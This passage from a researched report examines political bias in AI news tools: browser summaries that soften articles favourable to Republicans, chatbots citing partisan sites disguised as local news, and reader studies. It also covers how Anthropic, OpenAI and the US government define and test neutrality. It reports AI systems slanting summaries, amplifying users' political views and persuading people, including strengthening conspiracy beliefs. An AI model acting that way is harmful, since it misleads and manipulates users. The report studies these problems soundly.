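Xia and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for each article's topic and length and the outlet's leaning, and the asymmetry remained. In Chrome, the odds of softening were about 3.7 times as high for an article favourable to Republicans as for a comparable hostile one. Topic and length therefore can't explain the gap, but the regression didn't measure whether the criticism was central to the article.

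Grading errors may have contributed too. Suppose GPT-5.2 mislabelled 200 neutral articles as favourable and another 200 as hostile, then labelled all their summaries correctly. All 400 articles would appear to have been softened, even if the browsers had changed nothing. They would make up 24% of the 835 favourable articles but only 5% of the 4,203 hostile ones, a gap of 19 points, close to the measured 18.6. However, the same number of errors in the labels for Democrats would produce a gap of 17 points, and the measured gap for Democrats is less than two. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause unless they were much more common for Republicans.

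Edge, Chrome and Comet summarised the same articles, so neither the articles nor errors in labelling them can explain why Edge differs from the other two browsers. Edge softened 53% of the articles favourable to Republicans, compared with 40% for Chrome and 31% for Comet, but it treated hostile articles much as Chrome did. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but occasionally replaces "concise" with "neutral". It did so for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of articles favourable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may really be biased here, and the evidence supports that conclusion. Researchers could test this more directly by giving Edge pairs of articles that are identical except that the parties are swapped.

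### What happens to the whole stream

Softening individual articles can make the overall mixture more lopsided. The collection began with 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and 835 favourable to them, a ratio of about 5.0 to 1. If the browsers soften 22.6% of the hostile articles and 41.2% of the favourable ones, about 3,253 and 491 keep their stance, and the ratio rises to 6.6 to 1.

That calculation leaves out neutral articles that gained a stance when a browser summarised them. Across all the summaries, GPT-5.2 labelled an average of 3,444 per browser as hostile and 613 as favourable, a ratio of about 5.6 to 1. The neutral articles added about 120 summaries to the favourable group and 190 to the hostile group, but the favourable group grew proportionally more because it was so small.

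The three browsers had quite different effects on the balance. These ratios come from the labels for every article and every summary:

| Ratio | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile to favourable, Republicans | 5.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Hostile to favourable, Democrats | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Left-leaning to right-leaning | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Comet did not change the balance for Republicans, and Chrome barely did. Both brought the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning texts slightly closer together. Edge made the stream less balanced on both measures. All three slightly improved the balance for Democrats.

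The imbalance can be described as a difference as well as a ratio. About 31 of every 100 articles were hostile to Republicans and 6 were favourable, compared with about 25 and 4 of every 100 summaries. The difference between hostile and favourable coverage fell from roughly 24 to 21, so a company could truthfully say that its summaries had reduced the imbalance. A Republican could also truthfully say that favourable coverage had shrunk by a larger proportion than hostile coverage. The Republican has a good case for Edge, but there is little to dispute for Chrome and Comet.

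This collection gives each outlet roughly equal weight, which doesn't match anyone's actual reading. It also covers an election campaign and the first months of a Republican presidency, when the party in power would attract a lot of criticism anyway. The original 5 to 1 ratio therefore isn't evidence of bias in the American press. Someone who mostly reads pro-Republican commentary in Edge would notice the softening far more than these averages suggest.

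### Is softening a fault?

A summary of a single page should be faithful to its source, and softening the source's argument can make the summary less faithful. In an example from Xia and colleagues, Comet summarised an article defending Donald Trump as arguing that it was misleading to blame him for a problem. Edge summarised the same article as one that "discusses whether Trump is responsible" and argues that the criticism oversimplifies key facts. Comet's summary is faithful, and it is also neutral because it attributes the argument to the author without endorsing it. Edge's summary also reports the author's argument, but in a weaker form.

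The slant score may not show whether a summary is milder because it attributes opinions to their source or because it leaves them out. GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore views that a text "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". If a columnist writes that a tariff is a disaster and the browser writes that the columnist calls it a disaster, the score could move to neutral even though the reader still learns what the columnist thinks. Some of the softening is probably good attribution, and some is probably lost meaning. Telling them apart would require checking whether each article's main argument survived.

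The accuracy score can't be used to answer that question either, because it covers only what the summary includes. A browser could leave out an article's central argument and still score 100% if the article supported everything in the summary.

Condensing can also make an article harsher. An MSNBC article devoted 20 paragraphs to the "DOGE dividend", a proposal to send Americans cheques from the savings of a government cost-cutting drive. It included quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened with the claim that the cheques would almost certainly never come. Xia and colleagues found that 8.8% of articles without negative language got negative summaries, often because the summaries kept the criticism and dropped the mitigating context. But the browsers reduced anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it.

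### Partisan sites posing as local news

Other auditors have examined which sources chatbots choose when they search the web. These outside audits are especially useful because OpenAI left web search out of its own test of political bias.

In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots' answers to questions about the American midterm elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that posed as a local news outlet. Only one answer described a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, such a site was the only source named in the text.

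Two of these sites, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, covered the Senate race in Alaska. American Independent Media owned the first and One Nation, a group aligned with Republicans, owned the second, but readers could not tell this from the names. The Alaska Independent's name also resembles that of the Juneau Independent, an unconnected local newspaper that reported who owned both sites.

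ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 17 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 (29.2%). Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so these percentages are less precise than they look. The prompts also involved 12 particular sites, six on each side, so the audit doesn't measure how often chatbots cite such sites when people ask about elections in general.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. A search tool that applied the same rule to every site would still cite the busier network more, so a neutral procedure could produce lopsided results. To test whether the chatbots also favoured left-leaning sites, an auditor would have to compare citations with the number of relevant articles each site had published.

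NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells reliability labels. Its browser extension costs $4.95 a month, and NewsGuard advertises that subscribers see a trust score beside each source in ChatGPT and Gemini answers. An independent repeat of the audit would therefore be useful, but Politico, the publisher, did not carry one out. Still, NewsGuard's interest doesn't justify dismissing a simple count of citations, particularly since journalists at NPR, the American public radio network, soon found something similar.

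For *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. Its answer put the Democrat Sean McCann first, stated that he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of 10 supposed local news sites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race, and belonged to a wider group of 37 sites. NPR couldn't find out who ran them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

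Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited this network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. Huo notes that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which suggests that other companies could do the same.

Everything ChatGPT said about McCann may have been true, and he may well have had the most detailed published plan. But a rule that favours detail rewards whoever publishes the most, and somebody had set up a website to do that. The Beacon labelled its pages as "news articles" in its source code, where software can detect the label but most readers won't see it. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to write for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet crosses into deception.

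A developer could address this without judging anyone's politics by having the tool list a site's backers when they are known and flag sites that have written about only one candidate. The same rules would apply to the Alaska sites on both sides.

### Foreign propaganda

Chatbots seem better at rejecting false stories than at spotting hidden advocacy. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true, such as "why did this happen?" In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

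NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began by challenging the claim, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The six chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time on average. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the error.

The summaries at the top of search results did worse. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few cases.

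NPR also compared these tools with the links in ordinary search results, counting only complete failures to challenge a false story. Search summaries failed more often than the links. Chatbots failed less often, even though the comparison favoured the links, because a page of results passed if it had just one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, whether or not anyone would click on it. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the "failed" answers included useful context.

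Where a warning appears also matters. Meta AI accepted a false claim that a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. Its answer did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after the first few lines would have missed the warning.

ChatGPT told one tester that figures for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. Chatbots can therefore describe who is behind a claim, though only one of the 168 election answers did so. State media are well documented, but a search may have found little about a new website with a local name. A one-sided account of a candidate's plans, unlike a false story, may also contain nothing to disprove.

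### Why two audits disagree about accuracy

Xia and colleagues call browser summaries "broadly accurate". The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC reached a much more negative conclusion about AI assistants in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Their main finding was that the assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time, a figure The Sofia Globe's *Study* also reports.

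The tasks were different. A browser summarising an open page already has its source, while an assistant has to find sources, select current and reliable ones, and combine them. It can fail at any of these steps. The EBU counts poor sourcing as a fault alongside factual error, but poor sourcing hardly arises when the reader has supplied the article. Xia and colleagues compared each summary only with its article, so a summary that repeated the article's mistakes counted as accurate.

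The EBU's figure is a share of answers, while the 82.8% is a share of sentences. The summaries that Xia and colleagues checked by hand had about 10 sentences each. If each sentence independently had an 82.8% chance of being supported, only about 15% of 10-sentence summaries would be fully supported. The actual shares were 12.1% for Chrome, 25.3% for Edge and 42.1% for Comet. Across all three, nearly three-quarters of summaries contained at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support.

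By that count, the browsers look worse than the assistants in the EBU study. But many of those sentences had trivial faults, such as describing two stock indexes as Indian when the article hadn't. Invented claims appeared in 10% of the hand-checked summaries. The failure rate for the same summaries can therefore range from 10% to more than 70%, depending on which faults are counted.

Forum AI's 2026 audit of four chatbots found that 90% of their answers about the midterms were flawed, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts. The figure is raised by a broad definition of "flawed", which covers factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets. An accurate answer with one such citation would count as flawed, as would an answer that got the candidates wrong.

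Some of the disagreement may also be due to timing. The EBU published its study in October 2025, almost four months before Xia and colleagues began collecting their summaries. The study followed up a BBC study from February 2025, and the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Repeating it with the same questions would show whether the assistants have improved. Adding a test in which they summarise a single article would show how many of their errors come from the search.

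## What readers perceive, prefer and are moved by

An audit can show that a browser softened an article, but not whether readers thought the summary was fair or changed their minds because of it. Researchers who study readers mostly measure whether people think a text is fair, whether they trust it, whether they end up with accurate beliefs, and whether their opinions change. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

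### The hostile media effect

In September 1982 Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, and people argued bitterly about how far Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre. Sixty-eight called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab, and 49 neutral or mixed. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

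The pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the programmes favoured the other side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

Vallone and colleagues found two causes of perceived bias. First, someone who believes that nearly all the good evidence supports one side will think an even-handed report is unfair, even if they remember it perfectly. Second, the students in the study disagreed about what they had seen. Pro-Arab students said that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. The groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for this difference, so both causes seem to be real.

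The effect isn't universal. When the researchers telephoned 160 voters just before the 1980 presidential election, 66% said the media had been fair, although 89% of those who saw a bias thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed articles to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people felt strongly about either candidate by then. In the Beirut study, the partisans who rated themselves most knowledgeable saw the most bias against their side.

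### Can approval still be a standard?

The hostile media effect is a problem for maximum equal approval, the rule that picks the answer both sides are most likely, and about equally likely, to approve of. But the rule can still work, because it compares drafts with one another. If both sides rate every draft lower by the same amount, the rule still picks the same draft.

A problem arises when one side is more suspicious than the other. Suppose 60% of the left and 60% of the right approve of draft P, while 50% of the left and 75% of the right approve of draft Q. P wins. Then suppose politicians on the right persuade their supporters that AI is biased, and the right's approval of every draft falls by 20 points. P now has 60% and 40%, Q has 50% and 55%, and Q wins. The right gets the summary it prefers because it has become harder to please, even if everyone answers the survey honestly. A developer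 could partly correct for this by also asking each side to rate a text that hardly anyone disputes, such as a list of vote counts, and adjusting for the difference in their ratings.

The wording of the survey may also help. Asking "Is this biased?" encourages people to compare a text with what they think is the whole truth. "Does this fairly include your view?" is narrower, though people who misremember what the text contained will also answer it wrongly.

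Complaints from both sides also don't prove that a report is balanced. The neutral students in the Beirut study gave an average rating of 3.8, much closer to the pro-Israeli students' average than to the pro-Arab students'. Vallone and colleagues warn against concluding that the pro-Israeli students were right, because Americans who call themselves neutral may lean toward Israel without realising it, and the more knowledgeable neutral students gave ratings midway between the two sides. A company that hires "neutral" judges would have the same difficulty interpreting their ratings.

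It is much more telling when people say that a text favours their own side.

### Which way people think models lean

Many Democrats said this in a large American study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). A total of 10,007 Americans compared answers head to head without knowing which model wrote them, and made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

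On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the answers from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the answers from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as Google's, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI. On average, the perceived slants of Google's and DeepSeek's models were too small to distinguish statistically from neutral.

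Democrats saw a slant to the left. The hostile media effect can't explain this result, because it would have led them to see a slant to the right. Many of the answers therefore probably did favour the left.

But these slants were fairly easy to see for anyone who follows politics. One of Alibaba's models wrote that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A news summary that leaves out a forecast of job losses is much harder to judge, because readers who don't know about the forecast won't notice that it's missing. Even open partisanship can be hard to recognise. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which people correctly identified the partisan identity a model was playing only 46% of the time.

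When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral, people thought the new answers were less biased and of higher quality than the originals, and said they were more likely to use the model. In one new answer, a Google model gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty and noted that Americans had not reached a consensus. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so some of the improvement in ratings may have come from sounding neutral.

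Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that OpenAI responded to the study, and that the researchers replied that they had measured how users perceive models, not what companies intend. Both sides could be right, since a company can aim for neutrality and still produce answers that most people think are slanted.

The researchers repeated the test on models available in late summer 2025. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that people again saw all the major models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and that Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five. This time, people saw the strongest slant in xAI's Grok. In Stray and colleagues' 2026 study, however, Grok's ordinary answers were about equally popular with liberals and conservatives. Approval isn't the same as perceived slant, but the contrast suggests that a rating of one version of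 a model may not apply to a later one.

All these questions were about values, and none of the answers was a news summary. Hall accepts that people may see a correct answer as biased, and plans to test questions on which the facts are clear.

### Rewriting headlines for the other side

Feroz and Kunst had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines and their one-line descriptions from the left-leaning channel MSNBC to test whether conservatives would trust the rewritten versions more.

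In the first experiment, o3-mini could only replace emotional words with milder ones. For example, it changed "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" to "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". The 176 conservatives who took part didn't find the new versions any less biased, more trustworthy or more complete. Another group of conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, rated the milder ones slightly less biased (59 out of 100, compared with 63), but ordinary readers don't have a second version to compare a summary with.

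In the second experiment, o3-mini could restructure the sentences to suit a conservative style. The same headline now described Trump's action as "viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and liberals' trust rose by 0.16, though some liberals might have been expected to resent the softer headline.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants both sides to trust a summary, but the rewriting may have changed the headlines' meaning. When other conservatives compared the restructured versions with the originals, they judged that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed 38% of the time, compared with 24% for the word swaps. "Viewed as" also leaves out who holds the view. The columnist asserted that the order allowed discrimination, and a faithful summary would attribute that claim to the columnist.

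Feroz and Kunst also asked six OpenAI models to answer as if they were the participants. All six predicted that the word swaps would work, and three wrongly predicted that the restructured headlines would put liberals off. This is a reason for developers to be wary of replacing surveys with predictions. Stray's plan for maximum equal approval also uses predictions, but from a model trained on real survey answers, which might be more accurate.

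### What trust depends on

In both headline experiments, trust depended much more on whether people had recently seen the topic in the news than on how o3-mini had worded the headline. A one-standard-deviation increase in familiarity was associated with almost 0.9 points more trust, more than twice the effect of restructuring on conservatives. A tool could therefore gain trust by sticking to familiar stories, without being any more neutral.

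Trust also depends on what a publisher tells readers about its use of AI. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Rewrites the News* that disclosing a language model's involvement made articles seem modestly more trustworthy. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a detailed disclosure lowered trust and subscriptions, while a one-line notice gave much the same results as no notice. But people checked sources least when there was no disclosure. A publisher that tried only to maximise trust would therefore avoid detailed disclosures, even though the less trusting readers might be better informed.

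### Summaries that change opinions

In most research on whether AI can change political opinions, people chat with a model, and few experiments test summaries. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) believed their study, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, was the first to test the summaries in search results. It covered raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food, which are publicly debated but don't divide people neatly by party.

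The researchers showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of twelve search results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some people also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from those results, under instructions to stress only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summary was already on the page.

Compared with seeing no summary, seeing a summary of the benefits made people's attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and seeing a summary of the harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Two readers of the same twelve results could therefore differ by about three-quarters of a point, on average, depending on what the summary selected. Summaries of the harms also changed people's support for public policies, but summaries of the benefits had no clear effect on it.

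People trusted the two kinds of summary about equally, although each presented only one side. The experiment didn't include a balanced summary, so we can't tell whether people would have trusted one more, or how far it would have moved their opinions. The links on the page were also fake, and people couldn't click on them. Still, the experiment shows that a balanced set of sources doesn't protect readers from a one-sided summary.

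A summary can influence readers' opinions even if nobody asked the model to take a side. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested accounts of two events, including the Seattle General Strike of 1919, and studied both slants that somebody had requested and "latent" ones that the model produced by default. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that chatbots can influence opinions even when the information is accurate, and that the effects are modest but liable to build up with frequent use. The build-up is a reasonable guess, because the experiment tested only single narratives.

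In conversations, a model can also respond to a reader's doubts. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues had people talk freely with a liberal, conservative or unbiased model while they formed political opinions and made decisions. The biased models influenced both. The position paper on political neutrality by Fisher and colleagues cites this work alongside an early 2024 experiment on voters by Yujin Potter and colleagues. More recent work, including a 2025 study of voters by Lin and colleagues, also found that models can persuade. These results make the worry about slanted news tools more plausible, but they don't measure how much a 60-word search answer would influence an election.

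### Verdicts that change beliefs

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Each chatbot began its answer by labelling a political headline true, false or unverifiable. People rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after seeing the chatbot's answer.

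In the first of two experiments, a chatbot's correct verdict raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. Both effects largely held whether or not the chatbot shared the reader's politics. The main exception was true headlines from the opposing side, which gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed to be from that side.

Wrong verdicts also affected readers' trust in headlines. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96, about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. A chatbot that labelled only half of all true headlines correctly would therefore leave average trust in them about the same. These chatbots were much more accurate, partly because the researchers told them to consult professional fact-checkers. The left-leaning one correctly labelled about 90% of true headlines and the right-leaning one between 80%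 and 86%.

He and colleagues also cite preliminary work by Costello and colleagues (2026), in which models strengthened belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they weakened it. This suggests that a model's persuasiveness doesn't depend on its accuracy.

### What people say they want and what they choose

There is little direct evidence about what politics people want in AI news. The Reuters Institute found that 45% of people prefer news that doesn't take sides, but this was about news in general.

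In the 2025 tests described by Free Systems, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted AI answers much higher in quality than answers that favoured either party. People may be less inclined to call an answer slanted if they like it, which could explain some of the difference. The test with neutral instructions is better evidence because the researchers changed the answers themselves.

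People's choices look more partisan. In their second experiment, He and colleagues showed 293 people examples of the outlets each chatbot used, then let them choose a chatbot. The left-leaning one, which used outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, attracted 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates. The right-leaning one, which used outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart, attracted 64% of conservatives.

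This doesn't prove that people secretly want bias, because participants had no neutral option and more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot. The hostile media effect suggests another explanation. People who think the other side's outlets are biased may choose their own side's because they believe those are fair. They would then sincerely want neutral news and still pick a partisan source.

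Users of the social network X can ask Perplexity, which is more neutral than Grok, to check facts. In preliminary work cited by He and colleagues, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that Republicans on X tend to ask Grok instead. But Americans who didn't know which model they were reading rated Grok's answers as the most left-leaning in late summer 2025. Some Republicans may therefore be choosing Grok for its reputation, or its owner's, rather than for what it writes.

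### Why a tool can pass and still be slanted

Each of the four measures could miss a slant in a summary of a wage law that will raise pay but, according to a forecast, cost some jobs:

| Measure | How a slanted summary could still do well | What the measure is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness | It leaves out the job losses, and neither side has heard of the forecast | Finding views that the summary omits or caricatures |
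| Trust | It sounds calm and covers a familiar story | Estimating how far readers would rely on a mistaken or slanted summary |
| Accuracy of belief | Everything in it is true, and the researchers' quiz asks only about the pay rise | Catching false claims and false balance that readers happen to like |
| Change of opinion | It moves some readers left and others right, so the average doesn't change | Showing which summaries most need checking for omissions |

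An honest summary can also fail. Partisans may call it unfair for including job losses, and readers who hadn't known about those losses may, with good reason, change their minds.

None of the four measures checks whether a tool applies the same rules to both sides. Tests of the text, such as swapping the parties' names, can check this, but they can't show whether an unequal rule does any harm. An experiment with readers could test for harm by checking, for example, whether Edge's softening of praise for Republicans leaves its users thinking worse of the party.

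The measures are also relevant to different arguments for neutrality. Perceived fairness matters most to those who think a society needs sources that political opponents can share. Trust matters for the same reason, provided the tool deserves it. Accurate belief matters to anyone who wants readers to judge for themselves. Evidence of changed opinions supports the argument from reach, because a slant is much more dangerous if it shifts the opinions of millions of people, even slightly, than if it has no effect.

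When the measures conflict over a factual claim, accuracy should usually come first. If conservatives trust a headline more because o3-mini changed its claims, the change is unfair to them, and they might stop approving of the headline if they saw the original.

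## Who decides what counts as balanced

Readers can judge a finished summary, but someone has to set the standard that developers use to train and test a model. In late 2025 the developers Anthropic and OpenAI each published a definition of political balance, and the US government wrote another into its contracts. All three definitions depend on values that reasonable people dispute.

### Anthropic's ideals

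Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its standard even-handedness, meaning that Claude should treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should also avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and offer several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". It should be able to pass an Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. This test is close to the standard of equal approval.

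Anthropic puts some of these ideals into the instructions Claude receives before each conversation. It also trains Claude by rewarding answers that fit a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. A third is that it isn't Claude's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives".

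Many teachers would reject that last trait because they think challenging people's views is part of educating them. Another trait is that Claude should not produce rhetoric that could "unduly" alter people's political views. This would be neutrality of effect without the word "unduly", which requires somebody to decide which changes of mind are legitimate.

The ideals also don't bind everyone who uses Claude. Companies that build products on it can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy, so a news app that runs on Claude may follow a standard that Anthropic did not write.

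### How Anthropic tests for even-handedness

Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and compares the answers. Its 2025 test used 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A model loses marks if, for example, it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

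| Model | Even-handedness | Standing instructions during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its developer's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its developer's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its developer's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its developer's |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude had instructions to follow Anthropic's ideals, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can make an appreciable difference. But Gemini still scored highest, so Anthropic's test does not simply favour the company's own models.

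A high score doesn't mean that each answer was balanced. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model can score well by writing two equally good one-sided essays, which is fair to people who ask for essays. But someone who asks what happened at city hall sees only one answer, so a news tool has to be balanced within each answer as well as across answers.

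### What 85% agreement shows

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. When Anthropic checked Sonnet's judgments of even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with them 92% of the time and Opus 4.1 94%. In a similar task with human graders, agreement was only 85%. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people.

Consistency makes a test repeatable, but it doesn't show that the grades are right, because graders who agree can share the same error. People may also agree less often than models do because their politics differ. If conservatives and liberals disagree about whether a pair of answers is even-handed, their disagreement is useful evidence about the answers that a single model's grades would hide.

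Agreement also tends to be high when most answers pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the human graders passed a similar share, their 85% agreement was barely better than chance, and the models' 92% was better but far from perfect.

GPT-5's and Claude's grades differed most for Llama 4. In the 250-prompt sample in the appendix to Anthropic's report, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one only said the issue was complex, or when one side got a more persuasive case. Claude failed those pairs, so Llama's poor score depends partly on Claude's stricter standard of even-handedness. That standard seems better for a news tool, because a vague paragraph about one side doesn't balance a detailed one about the other.

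### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins with the principle that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". To test this, OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, asking about each of 100 topics in five ways. The immigration questions ranged from an angry liberal one about "racist border militarization" to an angry conservative one about the country "being invaded", with milder questions in between.

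GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and bias scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

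OpenAI also wrote example answers to illustrate the standards in its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and used those answers to develop and check the grading. The test therefore measures how well ChatGPT follows OpenAI's rules, but it can't show whether those rules are neutral.

OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, almost 10% of the political answers could be biased and the estimate would still be correct. OpenAI's test also leaves out web search, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT's choice of sources.

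Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests can give different results for the same model. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that a rent freeze is obviously right and tells a landlord, equally eloquently, that it is obviously wrong. The chatbot would probably do well on Anthropic's main score, because it treated both sides equally. Both answers would lose points on OpenAI's test for amplifying the user's slant.

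### Choices inside the tests

Both companies tested mainly American politics, and OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the two main US parties. OpenAI argues that its framework "generalizes globally", because early results show the same kinds of bias in other regions. The kinds of bias may be the same, since a model can leave out a view in any country. But a grader still has to know which views are legitimate in Sweden or India, and can't learn that from American party platforms.

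The tests also place politics on a single left-right scale. They have no separate question for people outside the two main camps, and adding these people could change which answer looks fairest, as it can with maximum equal approval.

Anthropic's test gives every pair of prompts equal weight. If each of its 150 topics had the same number of pairs, a model that was fair on 140 topics and one-sided on the other ten would score 93%, even if those ten included abortion, immigration and the other issues that decided the last election. Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. But campaigners influence what the public thinks is important, so weighting topics this way would give them some influence over the test.

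The companies have opened these choices to criticism. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic can add Swedish topics or a third side and run the test again. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, according to its *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025). OpenAI still decides what to do with their advice.

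### The US government's definition

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the principles in memo M-26-04 (Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*).

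The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

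That last rule is mostly about neutrality of aim. A company would not break it if its training text unintentionally made its model lean left. A company could also give its model partisan instructions without breaking the rule if it showed them to users.

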